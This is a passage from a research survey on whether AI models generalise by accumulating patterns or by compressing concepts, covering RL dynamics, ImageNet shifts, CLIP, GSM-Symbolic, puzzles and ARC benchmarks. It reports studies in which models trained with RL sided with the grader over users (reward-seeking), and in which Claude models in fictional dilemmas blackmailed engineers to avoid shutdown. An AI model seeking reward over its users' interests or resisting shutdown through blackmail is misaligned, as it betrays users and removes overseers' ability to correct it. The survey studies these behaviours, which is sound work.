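*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If a model makes 10,000 practice attempts spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be practised in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that falls to 10, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be practised in all 10,000.

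A trait can spread even if the reward takes no account of it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how strongly an output shows the trait, w is the factor by which training makes that output more or less common, and bars mean averages. Suppose half of a model's outputs mention the grader, and training makes those outputs 1.2 times as common and the rest 0.8 times as common. The covariance is 0.1 and the average of w is 1, so the share of outputs that mention the grader rises from 50% to 60%. In the paper's toy experiment, the reward depended only on an action's quality. A trait that correlated positively with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait that no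 output displays cannot spread in this way.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how training on varied environments could lead a model to seek reward. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. The model being trained learns both approaches, improves faster at whichever it uses more, and could eventually reach a perfect score with either. In a single environment, reward-seeking comes to dominate if it starts with an advantage or improves fast enough to catch up. With many environments, improvement in one carries over to others. If reward-seeking is on average more successful at the start and carries over at least as well as skill at particular tasks, adding environments makes it more likely to dominate, and enough of them can make up for a very low initial tendency to seek reward.

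The post's author calls some of the assumptions strong and unrealistic, and wants experiments before anyone develops the mathematics further. One such assumption is that a model that reasons about reward doesn't benefit from improving at a task directly. A reader commented that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, probably also generalises well across environments. Varied training should favour useful general skills for the same reason it favours reward-seeking, so the theory does not imply that variety is harmful overall.

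Reward-seeking would be a form of conceptual compression, since one strategy would replace a separate method for each environment. A reward-seeking model would also pass many tests of generalisation, because it would succeed in new environments where it could infer what the grader rewards.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small course project, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Both studies compared stages of training, so neither tested whether more varied environments would increase reward-seeking.

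## How models have performed on unfamiliar data

The longest record of performance under distribution shift comes from image classifiers. Most of it concerns ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "payphone" and "rocking chair". The standard test uses held-out photographs from the same collection. Researchers have since assembled test sets that show the same kinds of object in, for example, sketches, paintings or photographs taken from unusual angles. A person can recognise a rocking chair in all of these, and a network that has learned a compact concept of a rocking chair should too.

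### Accuracy on the line

Even a very mild shift in the data lowers accuracy. ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. People do about equally well on both sets, but most networks trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on the new one.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. For most shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite images taken years after those in their training data.

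Models of different designs and sizes fell on the same line, whether they had trained on 1% or 80% of the available data. More data of the same kind moved a model up the line but not above it. On one set of small images, even nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the line. These classifiers form no concepts. They only accumulate training examples and copy the label of the most similar one. Deep networks were more accurate, but at a given accuracy on the original data, they did no better on the shifted data than nearest-neighbour classifiers.

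The accumulation account predicts this result. If more data or a larger network were enough to produce concepts that still work when the data shifts, the larger models should have scored above the line. Overlap between training and test data is not a serious concern here, because most of the models were trained only on a known dataset.

The line does not hold for all data, however. In a set of tissue samples from breast cancer patients, models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals were between 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate on samples from a new one. The hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so some of these models had probably learned shortcuts based on the stain, but they could not be identified from their accuracy on familiar data.

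### Reading a robustness plot

A more accurate model usually does better on shifted images too, so a high score on them doesn't show that it copes unusually well with the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measured how far a model is above the line that ordinary models follow. They called this distance effective robustness:

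ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the value of acc₂ that the line predicts.

Suppose the line passes through 75% on ImageNet and 63% on the shifted images, a typical drop for ImageNetV2. The plots stretch both axes near 0% and 100%, because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, whereas going from 50% to 51% hardly changes it. If the line has a slope of 1 on the stretched axes, it predicts 69% on the shifted images for a model that scores 80% on ImageNet, and 83% for one that scores 90%. Taori and colleagues explain the measure with two hypothetical models, which we can place on this plot.

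| Model | ImageNet | Shifted images | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 69% | +6 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 83% | −7 points |

Model B gets slightly more of the shifted images right, but model A is more robust. A model unaffected by the shift would be on the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal.

The team evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including 86 designed to be robust. Most of these designs gave no protection against natural shifts, even if they helped with artificial ones such as added noise. Only training on a larger and more varied dataset helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always work. A network trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the line, but one trained on 300 million images from another source was 0.2 points below it.

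### Why CLIP was more robust

OpenAI's CLIP models were the first to score far above the line. They learned from 400 million images from the web by matching each image with its caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a payphone", and picks the closest match, so it needs no labelled examples from ImageNet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under seven natural shifts.

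Most of this advantage disappeared when they adapted CLIP to ImageNet by fitting a classifier to its labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy clearly improved on only one shifted set, ImageNetV2, which most resembles the original. The extra training apparently added patterns peculiar to ImageNet, as the accumulation account would predict.

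CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, any of which could have made it robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested these differences separately. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of training images by itself, because models trained on a random sample of a dataset fall on the same line relating accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data as models trained on the whole dataset. To test the effect of language, the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and this text using CLIP's method, and another on the photographs and their usual class labels. The two networks were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP.

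The researchers then kept CLIP's kind of data but removed most of the language. They trained a network on about 15 million varied Flickr images without captions, then on labels they obtained by searching the captions for class names. It averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions. The robustness came from the variety of the training images rather than from the captions, the phrases used for classification or the training objective.

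Both main accounts can explain why variety helps. Varied images might discourage shortcuts, so a network has to learn what a rocking chair is, or the web might contain so many drawings that they are no longer unfamiliar.

### Whether the test was really unfamiliar

Near-copies of test images in CLIP's training data had little effect on its accuracy. Radford and colleagues found a median overlap of 2.2% between their test sets and the training data, which rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, applied a stricter test. They removed every training image that was more similar to a test image than anything in ImageNet was, then retrained CLIP, and its accuracy fell only slightly.

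This seemed to be evidence of learned concepts, but the remaining data included around 11 million sketches, paintings and other renditions. In a second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise renditions and used it to build a training set of 57 million ordinary photographs.

| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
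|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The loss was about the same at every dataset size from 4 million to 57 million images. If more data alone led to concepts that apply across styles, the loss should have shrunk. The networks were all the same size, so the experiment doesn't test what a larger one would do.

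These results also contradict the simplest version of the accumulation account. Guessing among hundreds of classes would be right less than 1% of the time, so CLIP must have learned something from photographs that applies to drawings. Networks trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. CLIP's knowledge of objects therefore seems partly shared between styles and partly separate for each.

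Radford and colleagues found a similar weakness with handwritten digits, which were almost absent from CLIP's training data. CLIP read 88% of them correctly, fewer than a simple classifier trained on the raw pixels did. CLIP did well on computer-rendered text, which is common on the web.

### How often a concept appears

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured the effect of familiarity for 4,029 concepts, including objects, scenes and activities. They counted the training images in which both the picture and the caption showed a concept. They then compared this frequency f with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. The relation was close to

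performance = a + b log₁₀ f

If b is 10 percentage points, going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept adds 10 points, and gaining another 10 takes 9,000 more examples. This is a severe limit because most concepts are rare. More than two thirds of the concepts in the study made up a negligible share of the training data.

The accumulation account predicts that success depends on how often a concept appears in the training data. Near-copies of test images in that data could have produced the same relation, since common concepts are more likely to have near-copies. To check this, the team started with 200 million training images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images. Accuracy fell substantially, but its relation to frequency remained.

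The result is weaker evidence against conceptual compression than it looks, because many of the tests require names. For example, a network can't infer the name of the wormsnake, one of the rare concepts, from the animal's appearance. Even a network with excellent concepts of shape and colour has to learn the name from examples. A better test would require an answer that the network could work out.

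The team also built a test of 290 rare concepts, on which 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. Among the high-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose. This fits the finding of Huang and colleagues that larger networks retain more from rare examples, but the result doesn't show whether they retain separate facts or more general rules.

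### School mathematics with changed details

Arithmetic problems suit the question better because a rule can supply the answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, such as a discount on bills over a certain amount, and versions with a clause that doesn't affect the answer.

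In one math word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
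| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82% | 45% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 92% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. The evidence for this differs from column to column.

The drop in scores when names and numbers are changed is small and could have other causes. GSM8K is public, so some models may have trained on the original questions, which would raise their scores on those questions without reflecting how they solve new ones. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue that such comparisons often neglect chance. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 82% will score between about 74% and 90% 19 times out of 20. Phi-3.5-mini's 88% on the originals is within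 that range. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their statistical test but acknowledge that the differences are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

The smaller models' scores fell more steeply with extra clauses than they would if the models were following a reliable procedure with occasional slips. Suppose a basic question takes four steps, each extra clause adds one, and Gemma 2 is equally likely to get any step right. To score 79% on basic questions, it must get about 94% of steps right, so it should solve about 70% of questions with two extra clauses. It solved only 42%. The step counts are guesses, and a clause may add more than one step. Even so, the steep fall supports the accumulation account for small models. The scores of o1-preview hardly changed as questions got longer, as one would expect if it had learned a general procedure.

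The irrelevant clause caused the largest drops, and the errors followed the rule "use every number". This compact shortcut works on nearly all school problems because they rarely contain numbers that have no use. The accumulation and compression accounts predict it equally well, since both allow for misleading regularities in the training data. The drop shrank from 41 points for GPT-4o-mini to 32 for GPT-4o and 19 for o1-preview, which fits the third account. However, o1-preview also had extensive training in reasoning, so size alone may not be the cause.

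*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a forum post about the frontier models of 2026, points out that people still commonly cite the 2024 paper when they discuss what language models can do. But the paper's results give little reason to apply its conclusion to current models. GPT-4o had largely overcome the trouble with new numbers, and o1-preview the trouble with extra clauses. Of the three failures, only distraction by irrelevant details was still serious in the best model of 2024. Models that solve open problems in mathematics are unlikely to struggle with a longer school problem, though they may still be distracted by irrelevant details in an easy one.

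### Longer puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models from early 2025 on puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. In a river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

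Every model did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles reached a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves. With eight or more discs, which take at least 255 moves, almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were correct. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, usually well short of their limit of 64,000 tokens.

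*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the tests are at fault because they don't separate reasoning from the ability to write out a very long answer, and because some of the puzzles have no solution. Both objections are sound for the largest puzzles. A tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, which leaves fewer than two tokens per move within the models' output limit. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people.

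The objections don't explain the earliest failures. With eight discs, a model still has about 250 tokens per move. Claude also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. A small, constant error rate doesn't explain the collapse either. A model that solves 95% of 31-move towers would still solve about 66% of 255-move towers if its error rate per move stayed the same.

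The model did better on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of 31 moves than on a river crossing of 11, as the accumulation account would predict. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, while Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river crossings are rare on the web. But they didn't count examples in the training data, and the river crossing may be harder for other reasons, since it offers more choices at each move.

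The comment recommends accepting other forms of answer, to separate understanding an algorithm from carrying it out. For example, a model could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi. This would be a better test of whether it has the compact rule, but only for an unfamiliar puzzle, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are so common that a model could have memorised the program. Results for models from early 2025 are also weak evidence about later ones, especially those trained to work through much longer tasks.

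### Known parts in new combinations

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models have trained on, so the models' successes and failures are hard to interpret. In 2025 Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by training small language models from scratch on artificial strings of letters. The models learned to transform the strings, for example by shifting every letter along the alphabet, and to write out the steps. Their accuracy fell sharply when the tests used unfamiliar transformations, different lengths or a different format, though they often still wrote fluent steps.

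The accumulation account predicts this pattern, and hidden overlap cannot have affected the result. But the networks were small and were trained on a very narrow range of data. The third account also predicts failure under these conditions, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug addressed this in the same year by increasing both data and network size. They studied tasks built from a fixed set of components and tested networks on combinations absent from the training data. Suppose a task consists of three operations in a row, chosen from ten. There are 1,000 possible sequences but only ten operations to learn. They proved that a simple network can represent such a family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of components, even though the number of combinations grows much faster. In their experiments,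 larger networks with more data learned to handle new combinations. When a network succeeded, the researchers could also read the separate components from its internal values.

The researchers had deliberately withheld the test combinations from training, and the result directly supports the idea that scale causes compression. However, it depends on the training data covering enough of the possible combinations. If doubling always came just before squaring, a network could learn the two as a single operation and fail whenever they appeared apart. The networks also only had to combine components they already knew, so the result doesn't show how they would handle new operations.

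*-CFQ* (2020), an earlier study in which systems translated questions into database queries, found a more limited benefit. More training data kept reducing errors on new combinations, but these remained difficult at every dataset size tested. How much scale helps evidently depends on which combinations the data contain.

### Reasons and learned conduct

The same question arises when developers train a model to behave well, since the training cannot cover every situation in which it might misbehave. Anthropic had found that language models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes did harmful things, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing this in older Claude models.

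Training a model on cases like those in a test for misbehaviour improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Training it on examples of advising people who face ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the dilemmas in the examples were theirs. Documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why, also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well.

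Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses cut the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, and that adding ethical deliberation to the same responses cut it to 3%. It also reports that about 3 million tokens of advice had as much effect as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test.

The accumulation account correctly predicts the narrow effect of training on similar cases. It has more difficulty explaining the effect of training on advice, because advising someone looks different from refusing to blackmail an engineer. The compression account predicts that training will carry over if the model uses one concept of acceptable conduct both to advise people and to choose its own actions. The comparison between training with and without deliberation is less conclusive, because deliberation also gives the model more text to learn from.

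Overlap with the test is unlikely to explain the benefit of the advice, since the examples that most resembled the test gave the narrower improvement. Overlap is a greater concern for Anthropic's newer models. According to a shorter post, *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, while Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The scenarios had been public for some time, and the newer models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of them, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than good behaviour in an unfamiliar audit.

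A related experiment shows that training examples alone don't determine how a model generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents described. Because the examples were the same, the models must have used the documents to interpret them. Neither this experiment nor the work on advice compared models of different sizes, so neither shows whether scale makes such generalisation more likely.

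## Systems that learn rules from a few examples

The training data of a model trained on much of the web may include something similar to almost any test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed a different kind of test, in which a system has to work out a newly invented rule from a few examples and then apply it.

Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks. Developers can give a system any level of skill at a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a high score may reflect only what they supplied. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn a card game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, the first is far more intelligent under this definition. The definition also accounts for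 the range of tasks a system can learn and how much they differ from what it already knows.

His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule. The solver receives a few pairs of grids, each showing an input and the output the rule produces, and then a new input. It has two attempts to produce the new output, and every square must be right.

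In one puzzle, light blue lines divide the input into nine empty boxes. In the output, the middle box is magenta, the top one red, the bottom one blue, the left one yellow and the right one green, while the corner boxes stay black. To solve it, a person has to notice that a box's colour depends on its direction from the centre.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. The puzzles can still help distinguish accumulation from conceptual compression, whatever we call the ability they measure.

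### Why so few examples

Under the accumulation account, success depends on how often similar cases appeared in training. A rule invented for a single puzzle should hardly ever have appeared there, and three examples are too few to accumulate patterns for it. A system that keeps solving such puzzles must be finding rules, unless the puzzles are less new than they look.

The Occam bound can't explain why the rules a solver finds are correct. If a 50-bit rule fits three examples perfectly, the bound with δ = 0.01 limits its error rate to about (35 + 5)/3, or 13, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. A solver can succeed only if the rules that are short in the language it uses are the ones puzzle designers tend to choose. Chollet therefore based ARC on an explicit set of assumptions, involving ideas such as objects, counting and basic geometry, that he thought were close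 to those people are born with.

The evaluation puzzles use new rules, but Vakde points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed to solve them also appears in the training puzzles. A system might therefore succeed by combining concepts it already has, and a developer could generate millions of practice puzzles to teach it those concepts, so scores are easiest to interpret for small systems whose training data are public.

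### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

The right rule can make a puzzle's description much shorter. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) measured this for one puzzle, counting each example ten times to penalise errors more heavily. Without a useful rule, the output grids took 1,714 bits to describe. The right rule took 54 bits and fully determined the outputs.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, applied the same idea to a neural network called CompressARC. It has only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains on that puzzle alone:

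1. The program draws a block of random numbers, z, from a distribution with an adjustable average μ and spread Σ.
2. The network converts z into probabilities for the colour of every square in every grid, including the missing output.
3. Training adjusts the network, μ and Σ to reduce the loss below.
4. After 2,000 adjustments, which take about 20 minutes, the program takes its two guesses from the network's versions of the missing grid.

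loss = KL(N(μ, Σ)‖N(0, I)) + cross-entropy on the known grids

The first term measures the information in z, which is zero if z is standard random noise, N(0, I). The second measures the information needed to correct the network's predictions of the known grids. Neither term includes the missing grid, so the network fills it in with whatever follows from its short description of the known grids.

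CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. An ordinary image network trained on the same single puzzle solved 0.75%.

On the puzzle with nine boxes, CompressARC found the rule in stages. After 50 adjustments, its guesses had light blue lines in the right places. After 200, they had blobs of colour that stopped at the lines, and after 350, most boxes had the right colour for their direction, though the middle box took longer. By the end, only four of the 18 parts of z still carried information. They included the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, so the researchers could read much of the rule from z. In some repeat runs, one of the four parts also lost its information, and the network then usually failed to solve the puzzle.

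This is good evidence that favouring short descriptions can produce a rule that works on a new case. But the loss omits the network's weights, which are part of the description. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 1.2 million bits, whereas a ten-by-ten grid with ten possible colours takes at most 332. The network could therefore store part of a puzzle in its weights without adding to the loss.

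Liao and Gu also supplied a lot of prior knowledge. They designed the network so that rotating a puzzle, flipping it or swapping its colours makes no difference, and gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one square. They used the public training puzzles to help choose this design. In Chollet's terms, some of the system's skill came from this prior knowledge. Prior knowledge alone can solve many puzzles. A brute-force search through possible rules, without any training, solved 40% of another set of ARC puzzles. CompressARC scored only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in 2025, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the benchmark.

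### Refining an answer

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) drew wide attention in mid-2025, when its developers reported that it solved 41% of the original ARC-AGI puzzles with only 27 million parameters. They credited its brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning module and a fast working module take turns. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes a test of this explanation. HRM solved 32% of a hidden set of puzzles, at $1.48 per puzzle. The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time.

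| Change to HRM | Accuracy on public puzzles |
|---|---|
| Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Letting the model refine its answer once instead of never | Rises by 13 points |
| Allowing up to eight passes instead of one | Doubles |
| Training only on examples from the evaluation puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |

Performance depended heavily on repeated refinement of the answer and very little on the two modules. Most of the benefit came from refining during training. A model trained with refinement did over 15 points better even when it had only one pass at a new input.

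HRM had trained on the worked examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 evaluation puzzles, but never on the answers it had to produce. It still scored 31% when trained without the other 560 puzzles, so most of its ability came from learning the specific rules it would need. HRM receives the new input and a code identifying the puzzle, but not the puzzle's worked examples. It has to learn in training which rule belongs to which code, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without further training.

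In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. The network uses the input, its current answer and a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad six times using all three, then updates the answer using the current answer and the scratchpad. It runs this cycle three times in each round, for up to 16 rounds. Trained on the same 960 puzzles as HRM, with about 1,000 rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of each, TRM scored 44.6% on the original benchmark. It scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 after training on that benchmark's own, larger set of puzzles.

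Jolicoeur-Martineau tested which parts of TRM mattered by training it on 1,000 difficult sudokus and testing it on 423,000. TRM solved 87.4%. Its accuracy fell to 56.5% when training adjusted the network using only the last steps of each cycle. A network with four layers and fewer repetitions solved 79.5%, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Reusing a small set of operations worked better than having more of them, which runs against the idea that bigger networks find better rules, though only for networks trained on very little data.

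TRM depends on puzzle codes too. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM's accuracy dropped to zero when the code was blank or random, and that voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 points to its score. Vakde then trained a small, ordinary transformer from scratch on the training puzzles and the examples from the evaluation puzzles. It reached 44%, about the same as TRM, after an hour and a half on one graphics processor, for a total of 67 cents. A recursive design therefore seems unnecessary for this level of performance.

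HRM, TRM and Vakde's network show that networks can extract usable rules from a few examples and their altered copies. Ordinary training found the rules separately for each puzzle, so these results don't show that the networks learned a general method of finding rules.

### The record of large models

For years, pretraining did little to help models solve the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Even in March 2026, the latest models did poorly when made to answer without reasoning first. The breakthrough came in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% with very long reasoning. By ARC Prize's first estimate, a cheaper setting scored 75.7% for about $20 a puzzle, and the best score took 172 times as much compute. At the same price per unit of compute, that would cost about $3,400 a puzzle.

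ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles meant to be hard for reasoning models. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize reported that in December, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and a system the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition.

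ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed when they first played. A model gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

| Date | System | Benchmark | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | About $3,400 a puzzle |
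| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 a puzzle |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $30 a puzzle |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's competition entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | $26,000 for all games |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3 | 81.2% | – |

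The competition entries on ARC-AGI-2 also needed little computing power to run. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. If the test had 240 puzzles, each took about 12 minutes of one processor's time. But the entry relied on an open language model with 176 billion parameters, which had already gained a great deal of skill through pretraining. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69%, so pretraining on text is evidently not essential for solving a substantial share of these puzzles.

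The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table come from ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In a second set-up, the model also keeps its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this raised Astra's score to 99.9%, at $19,000 for the whole test. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% under the first set-up and 100% under the second. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6. The low scores of early 2026 therefore arose partly because models lost what they had already worked out, so they are weak evidence that the models couldn't find the rules.

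High scores may also come from training on similar tasks. All four leading American developers report ARC results when they release a model, so they have a reason to train this way. Their training data could include games like the hidden ones, though not the hidden games themselves.

### Whether long reasoning is a search for a short rule

Some models wrote down the rules of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra reduced the games to compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. But a model's description of its reasoning can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, claimed to add by carrying when it actually used a different method. Systems that run their rules as programs give stronger evidence that they use the rules they write.

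Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, required models to write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games in the standard set-up and 95% with this method, with no change to its weights. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the team reran games with low scores at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The program directly determined the plans, so the model was using an explicit rule. But that rule was in a file, and the experiment doesn't show whether the network itself contains anything as compact.

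A system that writes programs and tests them is in effect searching for short rules, where a rule is shorter the more likely the model is to propose it. If the model proposes the right program with probability p, that program is log₂(1/p) bits long when the model is used as a code, and finding it takes about 1/p attempts. A thousand attempts are enough for a rule of about 10 bits, and a million for one of about 20. Among programs that fit the examples, the model usually finds the shortest first, because it proposes that one most often.

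Pretraining affects this search by changing which rules are short. A model trained on thousands of programs for rotating images can propose "rotate the grid" almost immediately, while one that must build rotation from simpler steps may never find it. Accumulated patterns can therefore make new compact rules easier to find, which is one way both explanations could be right about the same model.

If each additional bit doubles the number of attempts, longer reasoning should help less and less. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as models think for longer. But models don't have to guess at random, since a failed program may show what needs fixing. Thinking can also replace trial and error. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, at a cost of $48,000. At maximum effort it scored 62.7% and cost only $26,000, because it needed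 fewer moves.

Case and Danger tested explicit search without a neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, AlexNot, uses hand-written pattern-matchers to guide its search for short programs that compress the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the winning neural system from 2025, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Searching for short rules evidently works to some extent without pretraining, but the best systems combine it with a language model's much larger store of ideas.

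A correct output still doesn't prove that a solver has the intended rule, because a different rule may give the same grid. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes checking whether a solver can apply its rule to closely related tasks. For the puzzle with nine boxes, a researcher could ask for the colour of a particular box, or for an input that would produce a given output.

### Learning from as little as people do

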